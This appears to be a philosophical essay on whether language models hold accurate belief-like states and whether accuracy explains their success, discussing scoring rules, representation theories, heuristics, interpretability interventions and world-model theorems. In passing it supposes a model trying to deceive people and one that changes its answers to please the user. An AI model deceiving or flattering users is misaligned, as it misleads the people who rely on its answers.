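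A model has no obvious stake in its score under such a rule, but the rule is still useful to researchers who read probabilities from inside the model, because it doesn't give a state a better score for being more confident than the facts justify.

How low does the Brier score have to be? Suppose a model must choose which of 100 claims to print in a guidebook, and half of the claims are true. Printing a true claim earns one point, and leaving a claim out earns nothing. In state A, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one, so its Brier score is 0.01. In state B, it assigns 0.6 to every true claim and 0.4 to every false one, so its score is 0.16.

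If printing a false claim costs one point, the model should print any claim to which it assigns a probability *p* above 0.5. It then makes the same choices in states A and B, and earns the maximum of 50 points in both. If printing a false claim costs four points, printing is worthwhile only when *p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.8. The model still earns 50 points in state A, but it earns nothing in state B because *p* never exceeds 0.8 there.

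| State | Probability for true claims | Probability for false claims | Brier score | Points if a false claim costs 1 | Points if a false claim costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0 | 50 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

State C has a worse Brier score than state D, which gives every claim 0.5 and so doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Yet when the penalty for a false claim is four points, state C does as well as state A, because its probabilities all happen to fall on the right side of 0.8. So a state can perform perfectly on one narrow task and still be very inaccurate.

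Accuracy matters more when the stakes vary. Suppose the penalty is *t* for printing a false claim and 1 − *t* for leaving out a true one, and *t* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best policy is to print a claim when its probability *p* is greater than *t*. This policy leaves out a true claim whenever *t* is above *p*, for an average penalty equal to the integral of (1 − *t*) from *p* to 1, or (1 − *p*)²/2. It prints a false claim whenever *t* is below *p*, for an average penalty of *p*²/2. These penalties are half the claims' Brier scores.

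For a system that acts on its probabilities and faces every balance of stakes equally often, a lower Brier score is equivalent to a lower average loss. Accuracy therefore explains success across many tasks much better than it explains success on one. A model that answers one kind of yes-or-no question well may contain something like state B or even state C.

A probe's output may differ from the model's own probability. Suppose a probe decodes a state as 0.6, but the model consistently acts on that state when a mistake would lose four times as much as a success would gain. The state then functions as a probability above 0.8, and the probe's scale is wrong. Researchers can't determine what level of confidence a state represents without looking at how the model uses it.

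### Sentences and maps

Counting true verdicts works well for internal states that resemble sentences, but some may be more like maps. Shea distinguishes two ways an internal state can be useful to a system in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). It can correlate with something outside the system, as when a brain state becomes more active the more objects an animal is looking at. Or it can belong to a set of states whose structure matches that of something outside.

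Shea's example of matching structure is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing "place cells", each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to become active together, even when the rat is somewhere else. Shea proposes that the rat uses this relation between cells to represent which places are near each other and to work out a route.

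A rat's ability to find its way does not by itself show that it has a cognitive map. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea discusses the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's suggestion that the rat might only store a list of pairs, each recording, much as a short sentence would, that one place leads to another. Shea agrees that "cognitive map" would then be the wrong label, and he accepts that the evidence for his account of how rats navigate isn't conclusive. Language models call for the same caution, because a long list of facts about cities could produce many of the answers that a map would.

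A map can be useful without being exactly right anywhere. Melbourne is about 470 km from Canberra and about 710 km from Sydney. If a model's internal map places each of the three cities up to 50 km from its true position, each distance is off by at most 100 km. At worst, the map puts Canberra 570 km from Melbourne and Sydney 610 km away, so it still correctly shows that Canberra is closer. The same map would not help someone decide whether they can walk from a hotel in Canberra to parliament.

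For map-like states, accuracy has to mean matching the world in the relations the task depends on. A map can be badly wrong about everything else. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth. There is no such sphere, but the picture gets the directions of the stars right, which is what sailors need. This may be the best way to understand the false but efficient world models that Hofweber and colleagues describe. If such a model worked, it would probably be because it got some relations right, and researchers would have to find out which.

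A model's internal map of Australia is relevant to belief only when the model uses it to determine whether a claim is true, for example that Canberra is closer to Melbourne than Sydney is.

### Is the explanation circular?

If accuracy is part of what makes something a belief, then "the model has accurate beliefs" might be true more or less by definition. The principle of charity raises this worry. If researchers search a model for a state that agrees with the facts, and call it a belief only if it does, they should expect the model's beliefs to be accurate.

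The worry is justified for the claims researchers used to find the state, but it doesn't extend to everything else. No rule of interpretation guarantees that a model has a state that passes the test, or that a state found with claims about cities will be right about chemistry. Charity also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the state. It does rule out discovering that a model's beliefs are nearly all false, even about simple matters. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this consequence. If a model represented truth and falsehood badly and this made no difference to its performance, they would see no point in calling those representations beliefs.

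A more serious version of the worry comes from success semantics, a theory of what gives beliefs their content. Frank Ramsey suggested it in the 1920s, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. The chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and for Ramsey this is why we can describe the chicken as believing that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte later developed the idea into the claim that a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy one's desires. For example, someone who wants to see the Texas capitol buys a ticket to Austin. The trip will satisfy her desire if the capitol is there, so on this view the state that led her to buy the ticket is a belief that the capitol is in Austin.

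On theories of this kind, saying that the trip succeeded because her belief was true means that it succeeded because the condition under which such trips succeed was met. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* states that these theories explain the truth of beliefs by the success of actions, not the other way round.

Another problem for success semantics is that it defines what beliefs are about in terms of satisfying desires, so it also needs an account of what desires are about that doesn't depend on beliefs. The thesis *Success Semantics* proposes starting with "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on the agent's other mental states, and treats true beliefs as making success more probable. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the theory's problems remain unsolved. The theory is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows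 whether they have desires.

Even on this theory, explaining success by true belief has some content. We can state the condition, which was that the capitol is in Austin, an ordinary fact about Texas. But the theory doesn't explain why the traveller's internal state keeps matching the facts from one trip to the next.

Shea's account supplies this missing part. What a state represents still depends partly on the behaviour it helps to produce, but the state must also have a useful relation to the world on the input side. Suppose a monkey has learned to choose whichever of two buckets holds more objects. Its brain has one state for each bucket, and each state is more active when its bucket holds more. According to Shea, these states represent numbers of objects because they correlate with those numbers and because this correlation explains how the monkey picks the fuller bucket. Saying that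 the monkey chose correctly because it represented the numbers correctly therefore describes how it succeeded, whereas its success would need a different explanation if it had memorised which bucket to choose.

Shea mentions the complaint that theories based only on the effects of a state explain about as much as saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. He replies that a relation on the input side gives us reason to think the represented condition holds when the state occurs. The account also lets us predict mistakes. If the monkey's state for the left-hand bucket is too active, the comparison and the choice that depend on it should go wrong in the corresponding way, but the earlier steps should not be affected.

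Not every mechanism benefits from this kind of explanation. Saying that a rifle's firing pin represents the movement of the user's finger adds nothing to saying that the finger moved the trigger and the trigger released the pin. The monkey's case is different because many sights and sounds can lead to the same internal state, and the same choice can involve many arm movements. Describing the state as a representation of number identifies what these cases have in common.

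This deals with the circularity fairly well for language models, although some remains. On Shea's account, a state can represent number only if it correlated with number while the system was learning, so some accuracy during training is built into the claim that the state represents number. Its accuracy on new cases still has to be tested. If we mark a thermometer in ice water and boiling water, we learn nothing when it then reads 0 in ice water, but we do learn something from its reading in a patient's mouth. Researchers can likewise use some prompts to decide what a state represents and others to check whether it explains the model's answers.

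It is less clear that the account tells us what a language model's states are about. Shea ties representation to the tasks that learning or selection has shaped a system to perform. If the relevant task is predicting text, the account doesn't settle whether the state that leads to "Canberra" is about Australia's capital or about what people write. Either kind of state could produce the same answer to many wordings of the question, so the feature that separates the monkey from the rifle doesn't separate these two kinds of state.

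Shea also says that he doesn't address beliefs in the book, and that he is "genuinely unsure" whether his approach extends to the conscious, reasoned thoughts that people express in words. This matters less than it might seem, because a belief-like state in a language model, as defined here, doesn't have to be conscious or offered as a reason. In these respects it is closer to the monkey's sense of number than to a person's considered opinion. But applying Shea's account to it is still an extension, and the account's success with rats and monkeys doesn't guarantee that the extension works.

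Yetman directs the objection about the misread map at Shea in particular. The objection is a reason to check how a model uses an accurate state before crediting it for the result.

### A working standard

For accuracy to explain a model's success at a task, the evidence should show the following:

- The state is right about what the task depends on more often than a relevant alternative would be.
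- The model uses the state when it performs the task.
- Making the state less accurate makes the model perform worse.

The alternative matters because a raw score can mislead. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a state that marks every claim as true will be right 90% of the time without telling true claims from false ones. To find out whether a state tracks truth and not popular opinion, researchers should compare it with a state that tracks popular opinion, and the test should include enough claims on which popular opinion is wrong. There is no single pass mark for accuracy, since states A and B are equally good for one guidebook and very different for another.

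Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the other two conditions with an imaginary experiment. A user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the claim as false, and the model recommends the newspaper, which gives some temporary protection. The new answer is worse, but it is what one would expect from a system that no longer believed that umbrellas help keep people dry.

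Researchers need to compare a targeted change to a model's activations with random changes of the same size, because almost any large change can make the model's answers worse. Suppose a model gets 90% of the relevant questions right, and random changes reduce this to 85%. A targeted change that reduced it to 40%, with mistakes that fit the altered claim, would be strong evidence, while one that also reduced it to 85% would show very little. If a targeted change has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may store the same information in several places and continue to work when researchers alter one of them.

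"Worse" has to mean worse at the task in question. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive people as much as one that is trying to inform them. Shea similarly counts as success both stabbing someone in the heart and catching a child who falls off a climbing frame. If researchers measured only how truthful a deceptive model's answers were, they might miss the effect of making its beliefs less accurate, or even see the answers become more truthful.

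Starting with true beliefs also makes it possible to find false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that researchers first establish a reliable way of decoding beliefs using claims that the model should get right, then apply it to claims where they suspect that the model is wrong or don't know the answer themselves. Uniformity matters most at this second step, because if the method works for cities but not for medicine, an apparent false belief about medicine may just be a decoding error.

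Suppose a method that works well elsewhere indicates that a model treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. If this is a real false belief, the model should also act on it, for instance by booking a flight to Sydney for someone who wants to visit the federal parliament. Researchers can then reverse the umbrella experiment and change the state so that it marks the claim as false. If the model switches the booking to Canberra, they have good evidence that the state caused the mistaken booking. If it still books Sydney, they may have misread the state, or the model may also store the mistake somewhere else.

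## Explanations of competence without belief-like states

The test with the mistaken booking makes sense only if the model has a state that marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. But a model might do well without any such state. It might rely on many narrow rules, or it might represent cities and numbers accurately without marking any whole claim as true. It might also treat claims as true only for the purpose at hand, or only while playing a character, which is different from believing them.

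These explanations are easiest to compare on a single task, such as completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the success argument, the model answers "Austin" because it combines two claims it treats as true: Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas. The answer is right because both claims are true. The same two beliefs should also affect the model's other behavior, such as how it plans a drive from Dallas to the state capitol or how confident it says it is that Dallas is in Texas.

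### A collection of heuristics

People can perform a difficult task without representing most of what makes it difficult. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) write that experiments show players catching a ball by using much simpler rules than solving equations. They are replying to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had written that a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations" for the ball's path. If the ball is already high in the air, a player can fix his gaze on it, start running, and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. This gets him to the ball, although he never works out its path and couldn't say in advance where it will land.

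The complaint that language models only predict words describes their task but not how they do it. According to the heuristics explanation, they might apply many rules like the player's, each right in some range of cases.

The crudest explanation is that the model looks up stored answers. Yetman points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, so a model that only looked up answers should fail on anything new. He accepts that models sometimes do look up answers, and cites evidence that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in training. "The capital of Texas is" could easily be such a case. But stored answers can't explain everything, as an experiment he describes shows. Researchers gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from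 another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They then shifted all the codes so that every pairing was unfamiliar but the colours kept their positions relative to one another, and the model got 36%. It still missed the right name most of the time, but remembered pairs of codes and names can't explain that result.

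A more flexible version stores patterns and matches new inputs to the nearest one. Yetman's example is an English–French translator that groups words by pairs of neighbouring letters. It has not encountered "kitty", but "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so it gives the translation for "kitten", *chaton*, which is a reasonable answer. But "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the translator will wrongly translate it as *chaton* too, unless it has stored a closer match.

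The strongest version of this explanation combines rules. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One rule might respond to "Dallas" by adding 3 points to every name associated with Texas, such as Austin, Houston and San Antonio. Another might respond to "capital" by adding 3 points to every state capital, such as Austin, Sacramento and Albany. Austin would get 6 points and the others 3. Language models assign probabilities in proportion to *e* raised to the score, so if these five names were the only candidates, Austin would get a probability of about 0.83. Neither rule singles out Austin, and the question need not have appeared in the model's training data.

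Rules like these let a model attempt many more questions than it has rules. For example, a model with one rule for each of 1,000 cities and one for each of ten kinds of answer, such as capitals, governors and universities, can attempt 10,000 questions with 1,010 rules.

The rules should fail when familiar cues suggest the wrong answer. The correct continuation of "The capital of the country containing Dallas is" is "Washington", but "Dallas" and "capital" still make "Austin" more likely. A rule that favoured national capitals would raise the probability of "Paris" and "Tokyo" as much as that of "Washington", unless another rule linked Dallas to the United States.

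BERT, an early language model, learned to judge whether one sentence implies another partly by checking whether the first contains all the words of the second. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". According to Yetman, BERT did well on common test sets, where the rule mostly works, but failed on a test set where it doesn't.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tries to predict the probabilities that language models give to words from the frequencies of short word sequences and from how similar a word is in meaning to its context. It suggests that models may learn to follow such regularities because of the nature of the prediction task. This kind of study can show that a model's outputs resemble what simple rules would produce, but not that the model uses those rules. Similarly,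 yesterday's weather predicts much of what a meteorologist says about today, even if she used a model of the atmosphere to make her forecast.

The best objection to the heuristics explanation is that the better it explains success, the harder it is to distinguish from its rivals. Anyone can account for a right answer by adding another rule after the fact. And once rules use one another's outputs, those outputs may be representations. If one rule turns "Dallas" into an internal state for Texas and later rules use that state, the state meets Harding's conditions. Yetman makes a similar reply about the translator, whose groups of letter pairs are already representations, although they represent spelling and not cats.

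The forum post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* proposes treating heuristics, including ones that feed into one another, as the basic units of a network's computation. A commenter replied that models contain many heuristics but also do some real reasoning, at least when they write out their steps. Research on chess also provides evidence against the view that networks use only heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that the chess engine Leela internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. But finding many small rules in a network wouldn't show that it had learned badly. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that such rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do.

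If a collection of heuristics explains a success, accuracy explains less of it. The ball player has to be right about the angle of his gaze, but he doesn't need an accurate internal state about the ball's path. The link from Dallas to Texan names also has to match the facts, but the model succeeds mostly because people usually ask questions for which the rules work.

### What happens inside a model on the Dallas question

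*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) had already examined whether models take the intermediate step in questions like this. It used prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked for signs that the model first identified Stevie Wonder and then used stored information about his mother. Models also make the telling mistake of stopping halfway on such prompts and giving the linking name, which is like answering "Texas" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

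In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and then changed the intermediate step. They built an easier-to-read approximation of the model, used it to find groups of features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", and altered those features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

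The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even on this one prompt, neither looking up the answer nor reasoning through Texas fully explains the model's answer. They warn that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes.

This result rules out a version of the heuristics explanation in which "Dallas" raises the score of "Austin" directly and nothing else contributes. The model could still be adding up points. If "Dallas" activates a state for Texas, and that state adds points to all Texan names, then replacing it with the state for California will add the points to Californian names, and "Sacramento" will score highest because it also gets points for being a capital. The swap shows that the model has a state for Texas and uses it, but doesn't show whether the model also has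 a belief about Texas.

### Representation without belief

Yetman argues that memorised look-up does not explain some of what models do, so the explanation must involve representations. But he stays neutral on whether those representations amount to beliefs. His argument is therefore compatible with a model that represents many things accurately without having any beliefs.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, describes a mechanism that might make this possible. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "France" is close to the difference between those for "Tokyo" and "Japan". If each place were a point on graph paper, with France at (1, 2) and Paris at (1, 5), getting from country to capital would mean moving up by 3. The same move would take Japan at (4, 2) to Tokyo at (4, 5). If a similar move worked for American states, it would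 take Texas at (6, 2) to Austin at (6, 5). A model that answered the Dallas question this way would have an internal state for Texas and a way of moving from an American state to its capital, but it would not need an internal state that marks "Austin is the capital of Texas" as true.

Accuracy still explains the success here. If the model had put Texas where Oklahoma belongs, the same move would have led to Oklahoma City. Someone who accepts this explanation can keep nearly all of the success argument's claims about accuracy and reject only its claims about belief.

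The obvious objection is that a model that reliably goes from Texas to Austin and acts on the result does treat the claim as true, so it is unclear what more a belief would require. The line between belief and mere competence is even harder to draw for board games, because a state that represents a particular square as black already represents something that can be true or false. Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish representations stored in a model's parameters from those that occur in its activations while it processes a prompt. People believe many things they aren't currently thinking about, so a model could have a stored belief about Austin without a separate activation for the whole claim.

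But the objection doesn't show that the model has a general way to mark claims as true or false. A system that can represent squares as black may be unable to represent "Proust was a French author" as false. Goldstein and Levinstein consider making this ability a requirement for belief, and say they don't yet have a full answer to whether models have it.

Someone who believes that Austin is the capital of Texas can also say which state Austin is the capital of, whether a friend who named Houston was wrong, and whether "Austin isn't the capital of Texas" is true. A model without a general mark for truth could have some of these abilities and lack others, because each might depend on a different operation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites a 2024 finding that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". One would expect this if a model had learned how to get from A to B but had not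 stored a claim about both.

Goldstein and Levinstein also think a model could represent something without believing it, because even philosophers who identify beliefs with inner representations usually say that those representations have to guide what a system does. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, its representations may not guide its behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model's beliefs might be stable and it changes what it says because it has a further goal, such as pleasing the user.

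The second reply needs independent support, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency. Agents that carry out long programming tasks provide some evidence of stable beliefs, since they seem to keep track of the state of the code over many steps. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, and that the agents' behaviour may come from competing tendencies produced by the different stages of training and the prompt.

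### Acceptance

A host who expects twelve guests may plan and cook as if fifteen were coming, to be safe, though she doesn't believe that many will. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, ask how anyone could rule out that language models accept claims without believing them. An accepted claim affects what the model predicts, may come up in many subjects, and has to fit with other accepted claims to some extent, so it could pass most of researchers' tests for belief. On this explanation, a model asked the Dallas question in a quiz treats "Dallas is in Texas" as settled for the quiz, but its answer does not show whether it would treat the claim as settled when dispatching an ambulance.

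Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell belief and acceptance apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances also vary with what is at stake.

This is harder to apply than it sounds, because stakes also affect what a believer does. Suppose a model is 95% confident that Austin is the capital and must decide whether to act on this without checking. If acting gains 1 point when the claim is true and loses 10 when it is false, the model should act, because acting is worthwhile at any confidence above about 91%. If a mistake loses 50 points instead, the threshold rises to about 98%, so the model should check first. Its behaviour changes with the stakes although its belief doesn't. The evidence for mere acceptance would be a model that, with the same information, acted when a mistake would lose 50 points but refused when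 it would lose 10, since no single degree of confidence can be both above 98% and below 91%.

Even that pattern would have another explanation. Friedman and Duede mention the view that beliefs can be fragmented, so that a person has access to different beliefs in different contexts. A fragmented believer would also be inconsistent between settings. To distinguish fragmented belief from acceptance, researchers would have to change only the stakes.

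Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can make distinctions this fine, and say that designing suitable data for one would be its own research task. They are right about a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences, because the list contains no variation in stakes. But nothing they say rules out training a probe on such a list, applying it to the same claim in prompts with different stakes, and checking whether its output changes.

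A bigger problem with explaining success by acceptance is that, in people, acceptance normally depends on belief. The host chose fifteen because she believed that about twelve would come and that running out of food would be worse than having leftovers. If a model has acceptances but no beliefs, something must still lead it to accept "Dallas is in Texas" rather than "Dallas is in Ohio", and to accept the true claim in thousands of other cases. Whatever this is, its accuracy explains why the model reliably gets the answer right.

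### Role play

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In a game of twenty questions, one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions, but it need not have settled on any object. If the player asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The model has only a set of ways the game could continue, even though the character it plays has an object in mind.

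On this view, the model answers "Austin" because it is playing a helpful assistant who knows geography, and such a character would give that answer. Given the transcript of the failed quiz, it would play the pupil and might say "Houston". This would explain why a model can get a question wrong even when it is able to answer it correctly, and why outputs change so much with the prompt.

Role-play explains a model's right answers less well. An actor can play a brilliant doctor because someone has written the doctor's lines. If he correctly diagnosed strangers in the street, the fact that he was playing a doctor would not explain how he did it. For most of the questions a model gets, no one has written the answers in advance. To play an expert convincingly when people can check its answers, the model needs the expert's accurate information.

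Neither acceptance nor role play is a complete alternative to belief-like states as defined here. A state that treats "Dallas is in Texas" as true and helps determine the output counts as belief-like even if it lasts only as long as the quiz or the role play. These explanations do challenge the further idea that the model brings one settled view of the world to every task.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

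We can't tell from the answer "Austin" which explanation is right. Yetman gives the example of a driver who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. If she fails, she may still have had a perfect map but met a closed road.

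Varying the task is a more helpful test of whether a model has beliefs. Swapping its representation of Texas for that of California doesn't distinguish belief from representation without belief, since the model should answer "Sacramento" either way. A better intervention would leave the representation of Texas alone and change only the marker that the model accepts "Dallas is in Texas" as true, if it has one. Comparing a model's decisions with the probabilities it states is also useful, because the two should agree if they come from one belief but could easily disagree if the model has separate rules for betting and for talking about confidence.

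The predictions below are tendencies, and a defender of any of these explanations could adjust it to fit a result it didn't predict. But each adjustment makes the explanation less informative.

| Explanation | Unusual inputs | Rewording | Interventions | Decisions compared with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Right answers wherever the model believes the relevant facts and can combine them | The answer stays the same | Marking "Dallas is in Texas" as false changes every answer and plan that depends on it | They fit each other, if the model reports its confidence honestly |
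| Collection of heuristics | Errors where familiar cues mislead, as in "the country containing Dallas" | The answer changes if the cues change | Removing one rule affects a narrow group of prompts | They may disagree, because different rules can produce them |
| Representation without belief | Right answers where the usual operations on accurate features still work | Questions that use a fact and questions about whether it is true may get conflicting answers | Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento", but no general mark for truth exists to change | They fit only where both depend on the same features |
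| Acceptance | Right answers when the purpose calls for the truth | The answer stays the same if the purpose and stakes do | Changing an accepted claim affects tasks with that purpose and may leave others alone | They fit within one purpose, but the confidence implied by decisions shifts with the stakes |
| Role play | Whatever the character would say | The answer changes if the new wording suggests a different character | Changing the character changes many answers at once | They fit as well as the character's would |

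## What mathematics shows about success and internal models

A proof might help us decide between these explanations, even though a single right answer can't. If no system could do well on some family of tasks without an accurate internal model, then we could tell that a system has one from its success on those tasks, without looking inside it. Researchers have been trying to prove results of this kind since at least 1970.

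### Good regulators

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room. In their setup, the system is in one of several states, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

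Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible always respond to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes opens a window and sometimes leaves it shut on equally hot days, and the room ends up at different temperatures. It could make the temperature more predictable by always using the response that produces the temperature that is already more common.

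This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator may respond the same way to every state. A heavy doorstop keeps a door open whatever the wind does, so it regulates the door perfectly, but it isn't a model of the wind in any useful sense. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions a related complaint that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "goodness" too loosely for their proof to support the title.

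*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that does involve beliefs. An agent is a good regulator if and only if we can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, and changes in those states as roughly Bayesian updates. But the theorem guarantees only that such an interpretation exists. A simpler interpretation may be more useful, and the "beliefs" may describe an environment other than the real one.

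### Adapting when the world changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) reach a stronger conclusion in *Robust agents learn causal world models* by requiring more of the agent. Their environment is a finite set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment, just as labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it. The agent must decide well both in the original environment and after any of a large set of changes to it. It knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the changed environment.

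Suppose 80% of the patients on a ward have an infection, and a doctor gains a point for treating an infected patient and loses a point for treating a healthy one. She then learns that, with probability *q*, someone has already cured the patient in front of her. The chance of infection is now 0.8(1 − *q*). She should treat if this is above 0.5, which means *q* is below 0.375. A researcher who doesn't know the infection rate can ask what she would do at each value of *q*. If she stops treating at 0.375, the infection rate must be 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

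The proof applies this trick to mixtures of many changes. If the agent always makes the best decision, the points at which it switches determine the probabilities and causal links among all the variables that affect the payoff. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The theorem fails only in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions.

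Causes matter here because correlations aren't enough to predict the effect of a change. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection occur together can't tell whether a drug that lowers fever will cure the infection.

The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it assumes that an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after changes to any relevant part of its environment. Even very good test scores don't show that a model does this. The theorem also excludes agents whose actions change their environment, such as one that books flights, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it.

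### Pursuing long goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) study agents that do change their environment. The agent moves through a finite set of states, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. The environment may respond randomly to its actions, but the probabilities stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of *δ* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

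Let *P* be the probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For example, suppose a robot must try a door 100 times, and the door opens on 70% of attempts. Before starting, the robot must commit to one of two outcomes, that the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A robot that chooses as well as possible will pick "more than *r*" when *r* is 69 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 70 or more. We can infer from the value at which it switches that the door opens about 70% of the time. If the robot sometimes chooses badly, the switching point is less clear and the estimate is less precise.

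For an event with a probability of 0.5, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Longest goals the agent can handle | Never worse than the best agent (*δ* = 0) | Half as good (*δ* = 0.5) | A tenth as good (*δ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 sub-goals | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

So an agent can fail often and its behaviour will still reveal a lot about its environment, if it can handle long enough goals. But its behaviour may tell us little about rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the estimate from even a perfect agent with goals of 101 sub-goals is only guaranteed to be within 0.014 of the true probability, so the estimate could be zero.

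Richens and colleagues also prove that no such result holds for agents whose goals depend only on the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. A model that predicts one word at a time differs from this sort of agent because its outputs are already probabilities for the next word, so we can read off its model of how text continues without the theorem. The theorem is more relevant to models that carry out long tasks, although real tasks are neither fully visible to the model nor limited to a small set of states.

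The original theorem covers only agents that never act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes do, and to agents that see only part of their environment. This extension requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that knew nothing about the door could always do at least half as well as the best robot by tossing a fair coin to choose between its two options. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't act randomly, much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences.

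In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose actions for a given goal depend only on its current state will fail almost completely at some sufficiently long goal. This is plausible, since an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to get through one hard step is less than 1% as likely to get through 500 in a row. The result suggests that we should expect real agents to model some parts of their environment accurately and not others. It doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed length and whose proof needs only about *n* of those goals.

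Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition, and make claims only where the agent passes. This also tightens the error bound. With goals of length 100, the bound in their experiment is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions where it had passed. When the researchers put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, it behaved erratically and often went in circles. But researchers must know the true probabilities beforehand to run the test.

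### A model that others can recover might not be one the system uses

These theorems show that someone could work out facts about the environment from the agent's behaviour, but not that any state inside the agent carries those facts or that the agent uses such a state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one.

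In the door example, the robot makes a single choice between two options for each value of *r*. A researcher can get the figure of 70% only by comparing many of these choices. The robot might have a hundred separate rules, one for each value of *r*, and no internal state that represents how often the door opens. Blockhead would also satisfy the theorem if its builders had stored a good action for every goal and every situation.

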